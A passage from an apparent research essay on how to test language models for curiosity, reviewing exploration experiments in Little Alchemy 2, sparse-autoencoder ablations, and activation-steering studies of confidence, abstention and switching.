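To test for curiosity, a researcher would find the pattern using ordinary factual questions that offer nothing to explore, then steer the model while it reads the description of article B and record whether it still prefers B. If steering raises the model's confidence in one answer to the question in B from 0.5 to 0.9, the information gain from B falls from 0.53 bits to 0.21. With a β of 2.9, the curiosity model then predicts that the subject model will open B 62% of the time instead of 80%. Replay predicts no change, because what people usually read next doesn't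 depend on the subject model's confidence. Steering has to target one article at a time, since an equal change in the information gain of both would cancel out in the softmax.

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) reports the best-known experiment of this general kind. It used Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine them to discover new elements. The game has 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work. The human data cover 29,493 players and almost 4.7 million attempts. Each language model had 500 attempts per run, and most models played five runs at each of four temperatures.

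| Player | Average number of elements discovered |
|---|---|
| o1 | 177 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 |
| People (within 500 attempts) | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |

Of the five models, all now old, the two that reasoned at length before each move beat the human average. DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly revisited possible combinations and past attempts, while GPT-4o chose quickly. Instructing GPT-4o to be more creative and avoid repetition did not significantly improve its results.

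Pan and colleagues then used two scores to predict which elements a player would pick. Their *uncertainty* score is √(log T/(t + 1)), where T is the number of attempts and t is how often the player has used the element. After 100 attempts, an unused element scores 2.15 and one used nine times scores 0.68. *Empowerment* estimates how many further discoveries a combination could lead to. For example, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to one. People's choices depended on both scores, while most of the models' choices depended on uncertainty but hardly at all on empowerment. o1 gave both scores more weight than people did. Raising the temperature increased the weight on uncertainty but not on empowerment.

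The team trained *sparse autoencoders* on the activations of the two Llama models. These networks re-express activations as units, only a few of which should be active at once. In the 70B model, the unit that best matched uncertainty was in layer 2, with a correlation of 0.73. The unit that best predicted the choice was in layer 1, and the best match for empowerment, at 0.55, was in layer 72. Pan and colleagues conclude that the model settles on a choice before it has processed empowerment, hence "too fast" in the title. Empowerment also came last in the 8B model, at layer 22, after uncertainty at layer 7 and choice at layer 15. But the layer where a correlation peaks is weak evidence of when the model decides, particularly after a search through thousands of units in every layer.

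The ablations provide causal evidence of mixed quality. In the 70B model, removing the empowerment unit lowered the weight on empowerment further. Removing the uncertainty unit made most of the model's moves invalid, so the team could not estimate its strategy. In the 8B model, removing the uncertainty unit substantially reduced the weight on uncertainty, and the model discovered fewer elements. Strengthening the units in the 70B model did not improve its play.

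The 8B result is what we would expect if the model had learned a procedure, but it doesn't show that it had. The uncertainty score depends only on how often the model has used each element, so it measures novelty more than it measures what the model doesn't know. The model may need a unit that tracks this count just to follow the game's history, which would explain why the 70B model stopped working without it. A better test would also remove an equally active but unrelated unit for comparison, and would intervene mildly enough to leave the rest of the model's behaviour intact.

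Later steering experiments come closer to this. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an option not to answer. They averaged its activations on 25 questions where it strongly favoured an answer over abstaining and on 25 where it barely did, and used the difference between the averages as a steering direction. On 500 other questions, the model abstained 66.5% of the time when steered most strongly towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence.

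Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to shifts in confidence and 26% to a change in how the model acts on a given level of confidence. This division is less informative than it looks because their measure of shifted confidence includes the probability of abstaining, which is almost the choice itself. They also built the steering direction from the difference between answering and abstaining, so it may partly encode a readiness to answer.

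A model can decline to answer without trying to find out the answer. In another part of the study, the models could ask an all-knowing adviser instead of answering, and their confidence helped predict when they did. But the instructions told them to ask whenever their confidence fell below a stated threshold, and the team did not steer them in that part. A good test of curiosity would steer the confidence signal and leave the models free to choose whether to ask. In *TRAPSBench* (2026), a direction inside Qwen3-VL-8B likewise controlled whether the model held back from answering questions about videos. That direction came from a different prompt than the one used in the test, so the effect is less likely to be due to wording alone.

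Steering can also change exploration without involving information gain. In *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024) studied a model that had to choose between two buttons with noisy payoffs. It soon settled on one button, even when both paid the same on average. They found a direction associated with undecided choices, and adding it to the model's activations made the model switch more and write about uncertainty in its reasoning. A shuffled version of the direction had no effect, and the original also worked when slot machines replaced the buttons. But it made the choices more evenly spread, which would also happen if the model became less sensitive to every score. They did not test whether the model favoured the more informative button.

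In *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) asked models to name as many animals as they could. Like people, the models listed related animals together and then switched to another group, and a switch became more likely as the animals most active inside the model ran out. Steering along a general "switch" direction raised Gemma-2-9B's switching rate from 0.29 to 0.70, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 0.07. Random directions of equal strength served as a control. The model learned nothing new about animals by naming them, so steering along the same direction could make it leave article A for B simply because it was more inclined to switch. A study of curiosity should therefore include an unfamiliar subject that offers nothing to learn. Steering that acts on uncertainty should change the model's preference for B but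 not its preference for that subject.

For a closed model, the researcher can supply estimates of uncertainty. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) compared the strength of a reasoning model's stated intention to explore with how exploratory its chosen experiments were. The relation was indistinguishable from zero on two of three measures, but positive on all three when the model had a tool that estimated uncertainty. A researcher could alter the tool's estimates and check whether the model's choices change accordingly. This would show whether the model uses the uncertainty estimates it is given, but not whether it has its own internal signal of uncertainty.

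A signal may still be relevant even if ablating it has no effect. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) found that suppressing some parts of a network can make others act as backups, in both base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Steering at several strengths in both directions is therefore safer than a single ablation. These tests take little compute compared with training, but they require many control directions and access to the model's activations.

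A successful intervention would be strong evidence against replay and would provide part of what Amayuelas and colleagues ask for before calling a system curious. It would not show where the procedure came from, because an imitator that learned from human text to look where it knows little would also need an uncertainty signal, and suppressing that signal would weaken its preference just as much. Finding the same signal in the base model would rule out later training as its origin. It would not show that the signal came from curious writing, since any good predictor of text has to represent uncertainty about what comes next. To find out whether the model learned to act on that uncertainty from curious people's text, a researcher would have to steer the filtered and unfiltered models in the same way and compare their choices.
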